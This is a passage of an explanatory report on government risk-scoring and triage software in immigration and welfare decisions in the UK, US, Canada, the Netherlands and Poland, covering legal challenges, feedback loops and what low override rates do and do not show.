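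The caseworker then answered questions about health, missed appointments, uncharged batteries and attempts to tamper with the tag. Serious, documented health problems could lead directly to a recommendation to switch devices, if a sufficiently senior official had requested it. Otherwise the recommendation depended on the person's record of compliance. A "red" result meant keeping the ankle tag and a "green" one meant switching to the handheld device. The program could not recommend an end to tracking.

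Faulty equipment could affect the program's result. If a tag had been out of contact for more than seven days without an accepted explanation, the program treated the wearer as non-compliant. Inspectors found that in one month, before the tool came into use, the contractor had to recall 907 devices because of a charging fault. A wearer who did not know that the Home Office had recorded a breach had no chance to explain that the tag was broken.

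Loosening the restrictions also took more work than keeping them. A senior official had to approve a switch to the handheld device and could send the decision back. The manuals mention only feedback for decisions to keep someone on the ankle tag. Caseworkers were supposed to consider whether tracking should continue at all, but the program supplied standard forms only for keeping or changing the device.

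Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, the Home Office carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews. It kept 1,542 people (87 per cent) on ankle tags, moved 210 (12 per cent) to handheld devices and stopped tracking 16 (0.9 per cent). Privacy International takes the last figure as evidence of poor human review. It may be, but the law makes tracking the default for this group, so even careful officials would probably rarely end it. The 16 cases also show that officials could choose an outcome other than the tool's two options. Results from manual reviews before or after the tool was in use would be better evidence of its effect.

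The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because it had not produced the expected efficiencies. Privacy International doubts this, citing a May 2024 letter in which the department told a man's solicitors that a support tool had produced a recommendation in his case. The date of the man's review is blacked out, so the review could have taken place before August 2023. The department's January 2025 bail policy still allowed officials to use such a tool.

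### The complaint to the regulator

Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025. It asked the regulator to make the Home Office stop using both tools or, failing that, bring them into line with data protection law. It argues that the department does not properly inform people, that it never carried out a separate data protection assessment for the tagging tool, and that its reviews are too superficial to count as meaningful human involvement. It also points out that the Home Office told the regulator it does no profiling, but accepts in its own assessment of IPIC that the program profiles people, with possible legal effects.

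Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the regulator is investigating, but includes no statement from it. The complainants' summary, Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), gives no outcome. The regulator acted on a similar matter in February 2024, when it found that the Home Office had failed to assess properly the privacy effects of a pilot that put GPS tags on people who had arrived by small boat and other irregular routes.

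### The risk assessment in New York

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people for suspected immigration violations, has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2013. Officers use it to help decide whether to detain someone, release them on bond (a payment they forfeit if they fail to appear) or release them under supervision. The Bronx Times reported in *Bronx Defenders secure settlement with ICE to end its secret practice* that the program considers factors such as family and community ties. According to the study *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, it was originally meant to discourage officers from detaining people who were neither dangerous nor likely to abscond.

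The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) alleges that by mid-2017 ICE had changed the program, which officers across the country used, so that it could no longer recommend release, with or without bond. In New York, the change came with what the NYCLU calls a "No-Release Policy", under which the local ICE office detained almost everyone it arrested. According to the ACLU statement *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the revised program also rated long-settled residents as high risk.

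In New York, about 47 per cent of people rated low risk were released between 2013 and June 2017, according to government data cited in NYCLU's *ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm* (2020). The share fell to 3 per cent between June 2017 and September 2019.

NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, challenged the practice in February 2020 in *Velesaca v. Decker*, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The judge issued a preliminary injunction ordering the New York office to end the policy and assess each person individually, as announced in ACLU's *NYCLU and Bronx Defenders Statement on Preliminary Injunction in No-Release Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs later returned to court and said that an ICE official had revealed that the agency was refusing to stop using the altered tool. The case ended in a settlement in which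 ICE agreed to make individual decisions on detention, as described in The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*.

The dispute had resumed by March 2025. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered no one bond between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 per cent. One release at that rate implies about 500 cases. The figures do not show whether officers still used the risk assessment by then, or whether it could again recommend release.

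### How much of the fall came from the software

The fall from 47 to 3 per cent is too large to blame on the program alone. Officers still made the decisions and could release people even after the program stopped recommending it. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* holds officers responsible, saying they manipulated the program by routinely detaining low-risk people.

Even before the change, officers had kept about 53 per cent of low-risk people in detention, so they were clearly not treating a low-risk rating as an instruction to release. The program may have recommended detention for some of those detained, and federal law makes detention compulsory for others, so this figure does not measure how often officers overrode the program. That would require comparing each recommendation with the officer's decision.

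Part of the fall in the release rate may also reflect a change in who was rated low risk. If the revised program moved long-settled residents into the high-risk group, those still rated low risk after mid-2017 had weaker ties to the country on average. This change is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because nearly everyone whom officers would previously have released would have had to leave the low-risk group.

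Other ICE offices offer a better comparison, because they used the same program. If they did not also adopt New York's policy, then

*effect of New York's policy ≈ fall in New York − fall in other offices*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the release rate for low-risk people elsewhere fell from 40 to 25 per cent. The software and any national policy changes would then explain about 15 points of the 44-point fall in New York, and local policy about 29. This assumes that the offices would otherwise have changed in the same way and that their officers responded similarly to the software. The second assumption could be wrong, because New York managers could have made officers especially reluctant to depart from the software's recommendations.

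The later figures also suggest that the detentions resulted from policy. The New York office released only one person during a period that fell mostly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, so the practice did not depend on one administration. This period also came after ICE had agreed to decide each case individually. Most likely, managers wanted officers to detain nearly everyone, and the altered software helped to carry this out. An officer who wanted to release somebody would have had to go against both the local policy and the program's recommendation.

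The British and American tools therefore need different remedies. The Home Office could ask caseworkers to justify acceptances as well as rejections. That would not have solved the problem in New York, where ICE needed to let the tool recommend release again and make clear that officers could follow that recommendation.

Removing an option also changes what an override rate means. Suppose an officer would release 47 out of 100 low-risk people. If the program recommends release for exactly those 47, the officer never overrides it. If the program can recommend only detention, the same decisions count as 47 overrides. After such a change to the software, a supervisor who looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that the officer had become careless or disobedient.

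A detained person could not have found the change from their own file, because a recommendation to detain looks the same whether or not the program could have recommended release. The NYCLU uncovered the pattern only after suing ICE for the release data of thousands of people, according to its page *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*.

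## Sorting visa applications by risk in the United Kingdom and Canada

Immigration enforcement tools recommend an action that an official can accept or reject. Visa offices also use software to sort applications into groups. This sorting does not recommend a decision, but it can change the decision by affecting how much time and scrutiny officials give an application and what they expect to find. An applicant in a slow group may also get her visa too late to attend a wedding.

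### The British streaming tool

In 2015 the Home Office introduced a "streaming tool" for visa applications. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), a report by the then borders inspector, describes how a series of yes-or-no questions led to a green, amber or red rating, for low, medium or high risk. Managers said the tool used data on known abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas. It also used nationality. According to Relocate Magazine's *UK abandons racist visa algorithm*, Home Office lawyers later admitted that the department kept a confidential list of "suspect" nationalities whose applicants automatically received a red rating.

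The table shows visit visa decisions at the Croydon office in January and February 2017, with the office's daily targets. The last column is based on an assumed working day of 7.4 hours.

| Rating | Applications | Refused | Daily target per official | Minutes per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 | 6 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 | 13 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 | 18 |

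Officials refused red applications 14 times as often as green ones. Much of that gap may be justified, since the tool was supposed to pick out weak applications. Officials still granted nearly half of the red applications, so they didn't treat a red rating as an instruction to refuse. Among applications to settle in Britain, officials in Croydon granted a larger share of the red ones (72.22 per cent) than of the amber ones (62.5 per cent), but those percentages could come from as few as 18 red and 8 amber cases.

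Bolt's main worry was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports the rating and overlook evidence against it. He warned that the tool could become "a de facto decision-making tool", especially for green applications, which officials decided very quickly. Staff told the inspectors that the rating was only a guide, but when the inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to defend them.

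More time can help an applicant, since eighteen minutes may be enough for an official to understand an unusual but honest application. It can also hurt, since the official has time to telephone an employer, and an unanswered call could count against the applicant.

The rules for checking decisions favoured agreement with the tool. Managers had to review green refusals and red grants, about 3,600 decisions in the two months, and Croydon had only five managers to do it. They had to review red refusals only as part of general quality checks. As with the enforcement tool IPIC, officials who wanted to avoid attention had a reason to follow the software. A later inspectorate report, ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, urged the department to "demystify" the tool. According to the Home Office's formal response, the inspectors also recommended checking decisions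 under all three ratings.

An accident at Croydon could have shown how much the ratings affected decisions. Someone temporarily deleted one of the tool's questions, and some applications that would normally have been green came out amber, though the applicants were no riskier than similar people who had applied a week earlier. If officials had refused about 4 per cent of them, as they did with green applications, the rating would have had little effect. A refusal rate of 10 per cent would have meant that the extra scrutiny or the officials' expectations had made the difference. Bolt reports only that the mistake created extra work.

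### How a risk rating can confirm itself

A tool that learns from refusals can create the pattern it is supposed to detect. The refusal rate depends on how carefully officials look as well as on the quality of the applications:

*refusal rate = share of applications with a serious flaw × share of those flaws that officials find*

Suppose 20 per cent of applications from each of two countries have a serious flaw. Officials find 40 per cent of the flaws in a quick check and 80 per cent in a thorough one. If officials refused more than 10 per cent of a country's applications in the previous year, the tool rates the country red and sends its applications for thorough checks. Both countries start on quick checks, so officials refuse 8 per cent of each country's applications (0.20 × 0.40) and the tool rates both green.

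One year a gang sells forged bank statements in the second country, and the share of flawed applications there rises to 30 per cent. Officials refuse 12 per cent, and the country turns red. The police then arrest the gang, and the share falls back to 20 per cent. But officials now check the country's applications thoroughly, so they refuse 16 per cent (0.20 × 0.80) and the country stays red. Out of every 1,000 applicants, they refuse 160 from the second country and 80 from the first, although the share of flawed applications is the same in both. To become green again, the second country would have to reduce its share to 12.5 per cent, below the first country's 20 per cent.

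Every refusal in this example is correct, but the process is unfair because officials overlook the same flaws in applications from the first country. If thorough checks also led officials to refuse 5 per cent of the sound applications, they would wrongly refuse another 40 people per 1,000. This would raise the red-rated country's refusal rate to 20 per cent and make its rating look even more justified.

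The strength of the loop depends on the data. Breaches by people already in Britain are a better measure than refusals, because stricter visa checks should reduce breaches among those admitted and so lower the rating. But the number of recorded breaches also depends on whom enforcement officers investigate. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British campaign group, said in a statement quoted by the news site DIGIT that biased enforcement and visa statistics together kept countries on the suspect list.

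The Home Office could break the loop by thoroughly checking a small random sample of all applications, whatever their rating, and calculating risk only from that sample. In the example, both countries would then have a refusal rate of 16 per cent.

### Withdrawal and replacement

JCWI and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, challenged the tool in early 2020. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) reports that they argued it discriminated unlawfully by race and that its feedback loops could lead to more discrimination. The Home Office withdrew it as part of its response to the judicial review. Neal gives 6 August 2020 as the date of the order to staff, while a minister's written answer, *Visas* (Malhotra, 2024), gives 3 August. The campaigners called it the first successful court challenge to an algorithm in Britain, but the department withdrew the tool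 before a court could rule. EPIC's *UK government agrees to stop using visa streaming algorithm* reports that the Home Secretary promised a redesign that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality.

The first replacement covered recent travel or residence, employment, the length of the visit and the cost of the trip relative to income. It did not cover nationality, but in October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities whose applications would be examined more closely. British law allows this kind of direct discrimination if a minister authorises it.

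The current system is the Complexity Application Routing Solution for visits, or CARS(V). Unlike the asylum summarisation tool, it appears in the UK government's public register of algorithms, where the entry quoted in Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?* calls it "semi-automated". The Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V))* (2023) explains how it works:

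1. The program looks for matches with risk profiles, which are combinations of characteristics that the department links to immigration abuse, and with contact details from earlier fraudulent applications. A profile may include nationality if the country is on the minister's list. A match makes the application "complex".
2. It then looks for a single strong indicator. A record of lawful travel can make an application "non-complex", while a declared criminal record makes it complex.
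3. It checks the remaining applications for nine favourable characteristics. An application needs at least three, including one that officials can verify from objective evidence or official records. All others count as complex.

Junior officials handle the simple applications and can grant visas but not refuse them. If they have doubts, they must pass the application to a senior official. Neal's figures for applications received on 1 November 2022, under an earlier version of CARS(V), show that an application's route affected its waiting time.

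| Route | Applications | Decided within 15 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-complex | 3,091 | 92% |
| Complex | 2,660 | 50% |
| Moved from non-complex to complex | 529 | 30% |

All standard applicants pay the same fee. Difficult applications take longer, and the Home Office was short of trained senior officials at the time. But sorting makes such a shortage worse for applicants whose cases go to senior officials, because junior officials who finish their own queue cannot help with the other.

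Neal found little sign that the route influenced the decision. In 81 of 100 sampled applications, inspectors were completely satisfied that it had not. In the other 19, officials had written that they took the route into account, but explained that this was standard wording. "We look at the case and don't trust the CARS", one junior official said. This is better evidence of independent decisions than the Home Office offers for most of its tools, though case notes and interviews would not reveal an unconscious expectation. Senior officials can also usually guess an application's route, since most of the simple ones go to their junior colleagues.

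Some of the worst practices that Neal found came from staff. At one office, they ignored the program when it rated applications from certain visa centres as non-complex, and sent those applications to senior officials. At one office, applications from first-time travellers from Africa had to go to a senior caseworker, although the policy did not require this and inspectors could not establish a legal basis for it. The Home Office (2023) said in April that it had already acted on Neal's recommendation to end practices that broke its policy.

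One risk profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular place, because about 6 per cent of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The other 94 per cent also went into the slower queue, and the profile didn't specify what officials should check. The Home Office replied that review by a senior official counted as additional scrutiny. Neal thought that, on balance, the system complied with equality law, but five of the department's equality assessments cited Wikipedia as a source of statistics.

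The feedback loop may also have survived. When Neal reported, a country could join the minister's list because many of its nationals had claimed asylum in Britain or because officials had refused many of them under two rules on deception. Officials find more forgeries when they examine visa applications more closely, though this scrutiny does not directly affect the number of asylum claims. Staff in Croydon were finding 80 to 100 forgeries a week among applications that the program had sent for extra checks, notably more than before it was introduced. That is a success, but the resulting refusals would also help to keep the same countries on the list.

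Malhotra said neither the streaming tool nor CARS(V) uses AI. That seems correct if AI means machine learning, but fixed rules can have the same effects, as with IPIC. The Home Office has used similar routing for student visas since August 2023, according to its *Complexity application routing solution* (2025), and extended it to marriage and family visas in 2025. Open Rights Group's *New report* (2026) says another tool still rates suspected sham marriages red or green.

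### Automatic approvals in Canada

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used data analysis since 2018 to sort visitor visa applications from China and India. In early 2022 it began extending the system to all visitor visa applications from abroad, according to IRCC's 2022 briefing for a parliamentary committee, *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*. Jagannathan reports in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that the department's automated tools sort hundreds of thousands of temporary visa applications a year.

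The system first identifies routine applications, such as those from some people Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. It can decide that these applicants are eligible. An officer then checks security and criminal records and makes the final decision. The system sorts the remaining applications by complexity and sends them to officers for full assessment. A related tool for visitor records also summarises basic application information in notes for the officer.

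IRCC stresses that the system never refuses an application or recommends refusal. In a May 2022 update to its briefing, IRCC said officers could assess the eligibility of simple applications 87 per cent faster with the system, leaving them more time for other applications. Specialists review the rules for discrimination, and officers fully review some of the applications that the system would approve.

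### Whether automating only approvals is harmless

Automatic approvals could benefit all applicants, including those who aren't approved automatically, by giving officers more time for the remaining applications. Suppose 10,000 people apply and officers spend ten minutes on the eligibility of each. If the system handles 4,000 of the applications and cuts the time for each by 87 per cent, it saves 580 hours, enough for almost six extra minutes on each of the other 6,000. But if the department uses the time to take on more applications or to cut staff, those 6,000 applicants gain nothing.

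IRCC does not say how it has used the time saved. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer interviewed by Jagannathan, points to internal figures suggesting that officers spend an average of less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. If that is also true of complex applications, officers are not using the extra time to read them carefully. But the average could be low because it includes many routine cases.

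The system can also change what officers expect. If 70 of every 100 applicants deserve approval and the system approves the easiest 40, officers see only the other 60, of whom 30 deserve approval. The officers' approval rate falls from 70% to 50%, although the applicants have not changed. Officers also know that the system did not classify these applications as routine, and could treat that as a reason for suspicion even though the system made no recommendation about them.

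The rule about previous visits also favours people from countries whose applicants Canada has usually approved. It cannot help first-time visitors, including someone whom an officer wrongly refused five years ago. She must persuade an officer again, while a similar person with an earlier visa gets quick approval. Past disadvantage can therefore persist even if the system never uses nationality. Jagannathan reports that in 2022 a parliamentary committee found that racial bias was a factor in French-speaking Africans' low approval rates for study permits, which had fallen to 27 per cent. The finding concerned a different kind of permit, and no comparable independent review has examined the results of the newer triage system.

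IRCC's safeguard would not detect these effects. Giving a full review to applications that the system would approve can reveal bad approvals, but not good applicants whom the system left in the slower group. To check for this, IRCC could give officers a random mixture of routine and complex applications without telling them which is which. If officers approve more of the complex applications than usual, the label has probably been affecting their judgement.

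Delay itself harms applicants, and the official assessment may understate that harm. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a University of Toronto study, compared IRCC's published impact assessment of the visitor visa system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Jagannathan notes that the department rates the effects of delay as at most moderate and reversible, while applicants described disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers. A visa that arrives after a wedding does not reverse the harm. The posts cannot show how common such losses are, because people who post about a visa are more likely than others to have had trouble getting one.

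Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires impact assessments only for tools that make or recommend a decision about a person. *Uses of technology across the department*, published by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), therefore lists no assessment for the tool that sorts study permit applications. IRCC has assessed the sorting of visitor visa applications only because the same system also approves eligibility.

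### Chinook in the Federal Court

Canadian officers also use Chinook, a Microsoft Excel tool separate from the triage system. It displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet and offers standard wording for refusals. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports that, according to IRCC, Chinook contains no AI and does not make or recommend decisions. Chinook may still affect decisions, because an officer who works from a spreadsheet may open fewer of the original documents, and the standard wording makes refusals quicker to write.

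In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant argued that an officer's refusal of a work permit was unfair because it relied on AI in the form of Chinook. The Federal Court disagreed, holding that an officer had made the decision and that, whether or not AI had contributed, the court's task was to judge if the decision was reasonable. BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions* overstates the ruling in its title, because the court did not find that AI had written the decision.

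Later applicants have had little more success. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* cites three more rulings from 2023, *Raja*, *Ardestani* and *Jamali*, for the principle that using Chinook does not by itself make a decision suspect. In the case it discusses, the court dismissed the applicant's objections as speculation because she had no clear evidence that Chinook had replaced the officer's judgement or made the decision unfair. HR Insider's *Is a decision maker's use of AI unfair?* instead concludes from *Haghshenas* and *Kumar* (2024) that fairness depends first on whether the software is AI. That would be a poor test, because a plain spreadsheet can also keep an officer from seeing a document.

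Applicants may find it almost impossible to get the evidence the court wants. In *Ocran* (2022), a challenge to a study permit refusal, IRCC had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets, so they were missing from the record the court received. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* says that the court dismissed the case on other grounds, without deciding whether the missing spreadsheets made the record deficient. In *Mehrara* (2024), the court considered Chinook again after an officer refused a study permit and a visa. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about such software.

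Applicants can still win if the written reasons are inadequate. Canadian law requires a decision to be transparent and to respond to the evidence, so a standard phrase about the purpose of a trip may not be enough, whether an officer or a program supplied it. Challenging the sorting is harder. Yameena Ansari, another lawyer interviewed by Jagannathan, says that applicants have no formal way to contest their triage category and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a part. Moayyed has seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. Officers may rarely use them, or may use them without writing them down.

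## Risk scores and profiles in Dutch and Polish welfare offices

Welfare offices also use software to sort people. The Dutch tax authority used a risk score to choose which childcare benefit claims an official should check. Polish job centres used a points system to divide unemployed people into three groups with access to different kinds of help. Officials handled the cases in both countries, but the software limited their choices.

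### How the Dutch model chose files

The Dutch state reimburses part of the cost of registered childcare. About 583,000 households receive the benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax authority pays in advance, usually before checking the claim, and settles the correct amount later, so honest parents can end up owing money.

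From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to select which new claims and changes to existing ones officials would review. It trained the model on past examples of correct and incorrect applications. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and an application had to score on several of them to get a high total. Each month, the 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials. The tax authority also described the rule slightly differently, saying that officials checked every application scoring above 0.8 and added the highest-scoring ones below that.

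One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The head of the benefits department said that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk but could not produce a high score alone. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated Dutch people with a second nationality as Dutch. The data protection authority found the indicator in records from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. The tax authority dropped it because it no longer helped to predict errors.

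Foreigners must be living in the country lawfully to receive the benefit, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It used citizenship as a rough substitute, so a Ghanaian nurse with a valid permit had the same amount added to their risk score as someone with no right to the benefit. The data protection authority concluded that this use of citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory. Computable, a Dutch technology news site, reports that the authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the handling of nationality data.

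The official who received a file knew that the model had selected it but not which indicators had raised the score. An official told that the problem may be a childcare centre 60 kilometres away can ask about the distance and close the file. Without knowing why the file was selected, the official has to look for anything that might be wrong.

### From selection to a repayment demand

A real family's case is hard to follow through this process because officials could not see why the model had picked a file, and parents could not get any meaningful information about the model. The family below is invented, but the rules are the real ones described in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on the data protection investigation and on *Unprecedented Injustice*, the December 2020 report of a parliamentary inquiry.

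A mother with a low income and no Dutch passport has childcare costs of €20,000 a year. The state reimburses up to 96 per cent for families like hers, so she receives €19,200 and must pay the other €800. When she reports a change in her children's hours, the model gives the change a high risk score. An official holds back the new payment and asks for contracts and proof that she has paid her share. The documents show that she has paid only €600 of the €800.

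The tax authority treated an incomplete contribution, or even a missing signature on the childcare contract, as enough to reclaim the whole benefit and stop future payments. She must therefore repay €19,200. The official can also label her a fraudster, however small the error. Because she received more than €10,000 in a year, she is automatically given a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which bars her from repaying in instalments. She has also lost the benefit that allowed her to work, and if she asks what she did wrong, she may well get no answer.

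Under a proportional rule, she would keep €19,008, which is 96 per cent of the €19,800 in childcare costs she can show, and repay €192. The all-or-nothing rule made her repay a hundred times as much. It also hit poor families hardest. A high-income family with the same childcare costs would have received 33.3 per cent of them and had to repay about €6,700 for the same mistake.

The debts drove some parents into bankruptcy, eviction or divorce. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes one affected couple, Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck, whose two daughters lived with a foster family and have only recently come home. Families could end up in this position even if the model had never selected them.

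### What the model caused and what it did not

The harm to any group of families depends on several things that different people controlled:

*money reclaimed = families × share checked × share of checks that find a flaw × amount reclaimed per flaw*

The model affected the share of families checked, while the repayment rule set the amount they owed. Suppose the model selects for checks 1 per cent of 10,000 Dutch families and 2 per cent of 10,000 others with the same incomes and habits. If a quarter of the checks find a flaw like the mother's, the Dutch families receive 25 demands and the others 50. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the tax authority reclaims €480,000 from the first group and €960,000 from the second. Under a proportional rule, it reclaims €4,800 and €9,600. Choosing files at random would have removed the discrimination, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have turned a minor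 inconvenience into ruin for families.

The 2-to-1 ratio is plausible. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights studied all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face supervisory action. But this finding covers several kinds of supervision, and many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, whom the nationality indicator did not affect. Any extra scrutiny of them must have come from other indicators or officials' own choices.

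The number of files also limits how much of the scandal the model can explain. At 100 a month, it would have sent officials 8,400 applications from 2013 to 2019. More than 69,000 people later applied for compensation. Even if each selected application had come from a different person in this group, the model would account for only about 12 per cent of them. The maximum could be higher, since the 0.8 rule may sometimes have produced more than 100 files a month.

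Many other cases began with a suspicion about a childcare provider. A special team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, investigated suspected organisers of fraud, such as the owners of childminding agencies, and examined the parents who used those agencies. The tax authority says the model did not select these cases. But the team sometimes looked up parents' risk scores to add to a tip-off, so a high score could make a weak suspicion look stronger.

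Officials also searched their databases by nationality without the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, although the alert concerned at most 2.5 per cent of them. They referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest", and a ban on the model would not have stopped either practice.

Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. It goes further than its source, the data protection authority, in saying that selection immediately suspended a family's payments. The authority says only that selection could delay a new payment, with any arrears paid after approval, so a family might get its money six weeks late rather than not at all.

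The model also had a reasonable purpose, which was to catch mistakes while the tax authority was still paying advances, before a large debt built up. A family that learns of an error after two months owes a sixth of what it would owe after a year. The check could have helped parents if officials had explained the problem and let them correct it. But the tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new fraud methods, which gave it a reason to demand repayment rather than help parents correct errors.

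### Compensation in 2026

The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, and compensating the victims has taken longer than promised. According to a February 2026 letter published by the Dutch parliament, officials had assessed all of the some 69,000 applications by the end of 2025. They rejected some applicants. Those recognised as victims received at least €30,000 each and €40,400 on average.

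Even the recognised total is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC quoted seven people closely involved in the assessments, who said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, the payments to them would total at least €600 million. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the mistaken payments delayed help for real victims. The ministry did not expressly deny the figure but said nobody could establish it without reassessing every file. It will not reclaim the money. The compensation lists are therefore an unreliable measure of how many families the tax authority harmed, and even less reliable for how many the model harmed.

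Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment are still waiting. One foundation that handles their claims settles about 300 a month and needs to reach 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). On 2 December the country's highest administrative court said it could not set a realistic deadline for the government's decisions on such claims. Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) explains that the court will keep ordering a decision within two weeks, its standard term. A court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, in a judgment published on 25 November. Three MPs, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), have raised the judgment with the government in *Een uitspraak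 van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### Three profiles in Polish job centres

The Dutch model selected people to check, but the Polish system went further by limiting what an official could offer. From 2014 to 2019, job centres assigned every unemployed person a profile based on their supposed "employment potential". A clerk interviewed each person at a computer and entered the answers, which the program combined with demographic data. GISWatch, an annual survey of digital rights, says each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the profile.

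The questions sounded open-ended but had fixed answers. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, gives the example of a question about the main obstacle to returning to work, which had 22 possible answers. A woman who could not take a job because the last bus left at four and her mother needed care in the evenings had to be recorded under one of them. HIIG reports that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

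The third group had the least access to help. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Giving less training to people it is unlikely to help is defensible, but a low score is weak evidence that training won't help. Someone with poor prospects can still gain more from a course than a person who would have found work anyway. To spend money well, a system has to estimate how much the help would raise a person's chance of finding a job, rather than the chance itself.

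People often did not know how the profile worked or what depended on it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and took away their right of appeal. Many did complain through administrative law, but it is hard to write a complaint without knowing which answer lost you points.

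Clerks could change a profile, but according to the commonly cited figure they did so in about 0.6 per cent of cases. The usual explanations are that they lacked time and feared having to justify a change.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the profiling system before the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in a statute which data the program could use. The Tribunal agreed in 2018, and the government abolished profiling the next year. The ruling did not settle whether the profiles were accurate or whether the clerks had any real control over them.

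### What a low override rate proves

An override rate combines how often the program is wrong with how often officials act on it. If one ignores cases where a clerk changes a correct profile,

*override rate = share of profiles that are wrong × share of wrong profiles that clerks change*

Clerks would change 0.6 per cent of profiles if the program were wrong in 0.6 per cent of cases and they corrected every mistake. They would also change 0.6 per cent if the program were wrong in 20 per cent of cases and they corrected only 3 per cent of the mistakes. Among 100,000 unemployed people, clerks would change 600 profiles in either case, but in the second case 19,400 people would be left with a wrong profile, compared with none in the first.

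The first possibility is hard to believe, because people who judge the same case separately seldom agree so often. The best estimate of agreement between American immigration judges was 78 per cent. Sorting the unemployed may be easier, but two clerks who each interviewed the same people would be very unlikely to choose the same profile 99.4 per cent of the time. So the clerks probably did not form their own view and compare it with the program's.

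Rarely changing a profile does not make clerks negligent. A sensible clerk who thinks the program is right more often than her own hunches will change a profile only when she sees a clear mistake. If the program really is better at judging borderline cases, her restraint helps the people she serves. The low rate of changes becomes a problem when she notices clear mistakes but leaves them, or when she has stopped checking.

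In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted it changed. Yet staff almost never departed from the tool's results, which suggests pressure rather than trust but does not prove it. Job centres may have found the tool useless because its results were accurate and only confirmed what clerks already knew. They may also have wanted to change the limits on help rather than the scores.

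Clerks could also influence the result without recording an override. A clerk who thought a man deserved a training course could choose, from 22 possible answers, the one that earned him the better profile. The override rate would then understate clerks' influence. The distribution of scores might reveal it. If 1,000 people scored one point on the unfavorable side of the boundary and 3,000 one point on the favorable side, where one would expect about 2,000 on each, clerks probably moved about 1,000 people across. These hidden corrections help the people a clerk likes or understands, and supervisors cannot review them.

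A job centre could separate the three main explanations with a few cheap tests. It could ask clerks to profile a random sample of people without seeing the program's result, and have a second clerk profile the same people to show how far clerks agree. For a month, it could let clerks in some offices change the program's result without justifying the change. It could also plant obvious errors in practice files and ask clerks to report anonymously what they noticed.

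| If the low rate reflects | Clerks who have not seen the result | When changes need no justification | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | Agree with the program about as often as with each other | Changes stay rare | Clerks notice and correct them |
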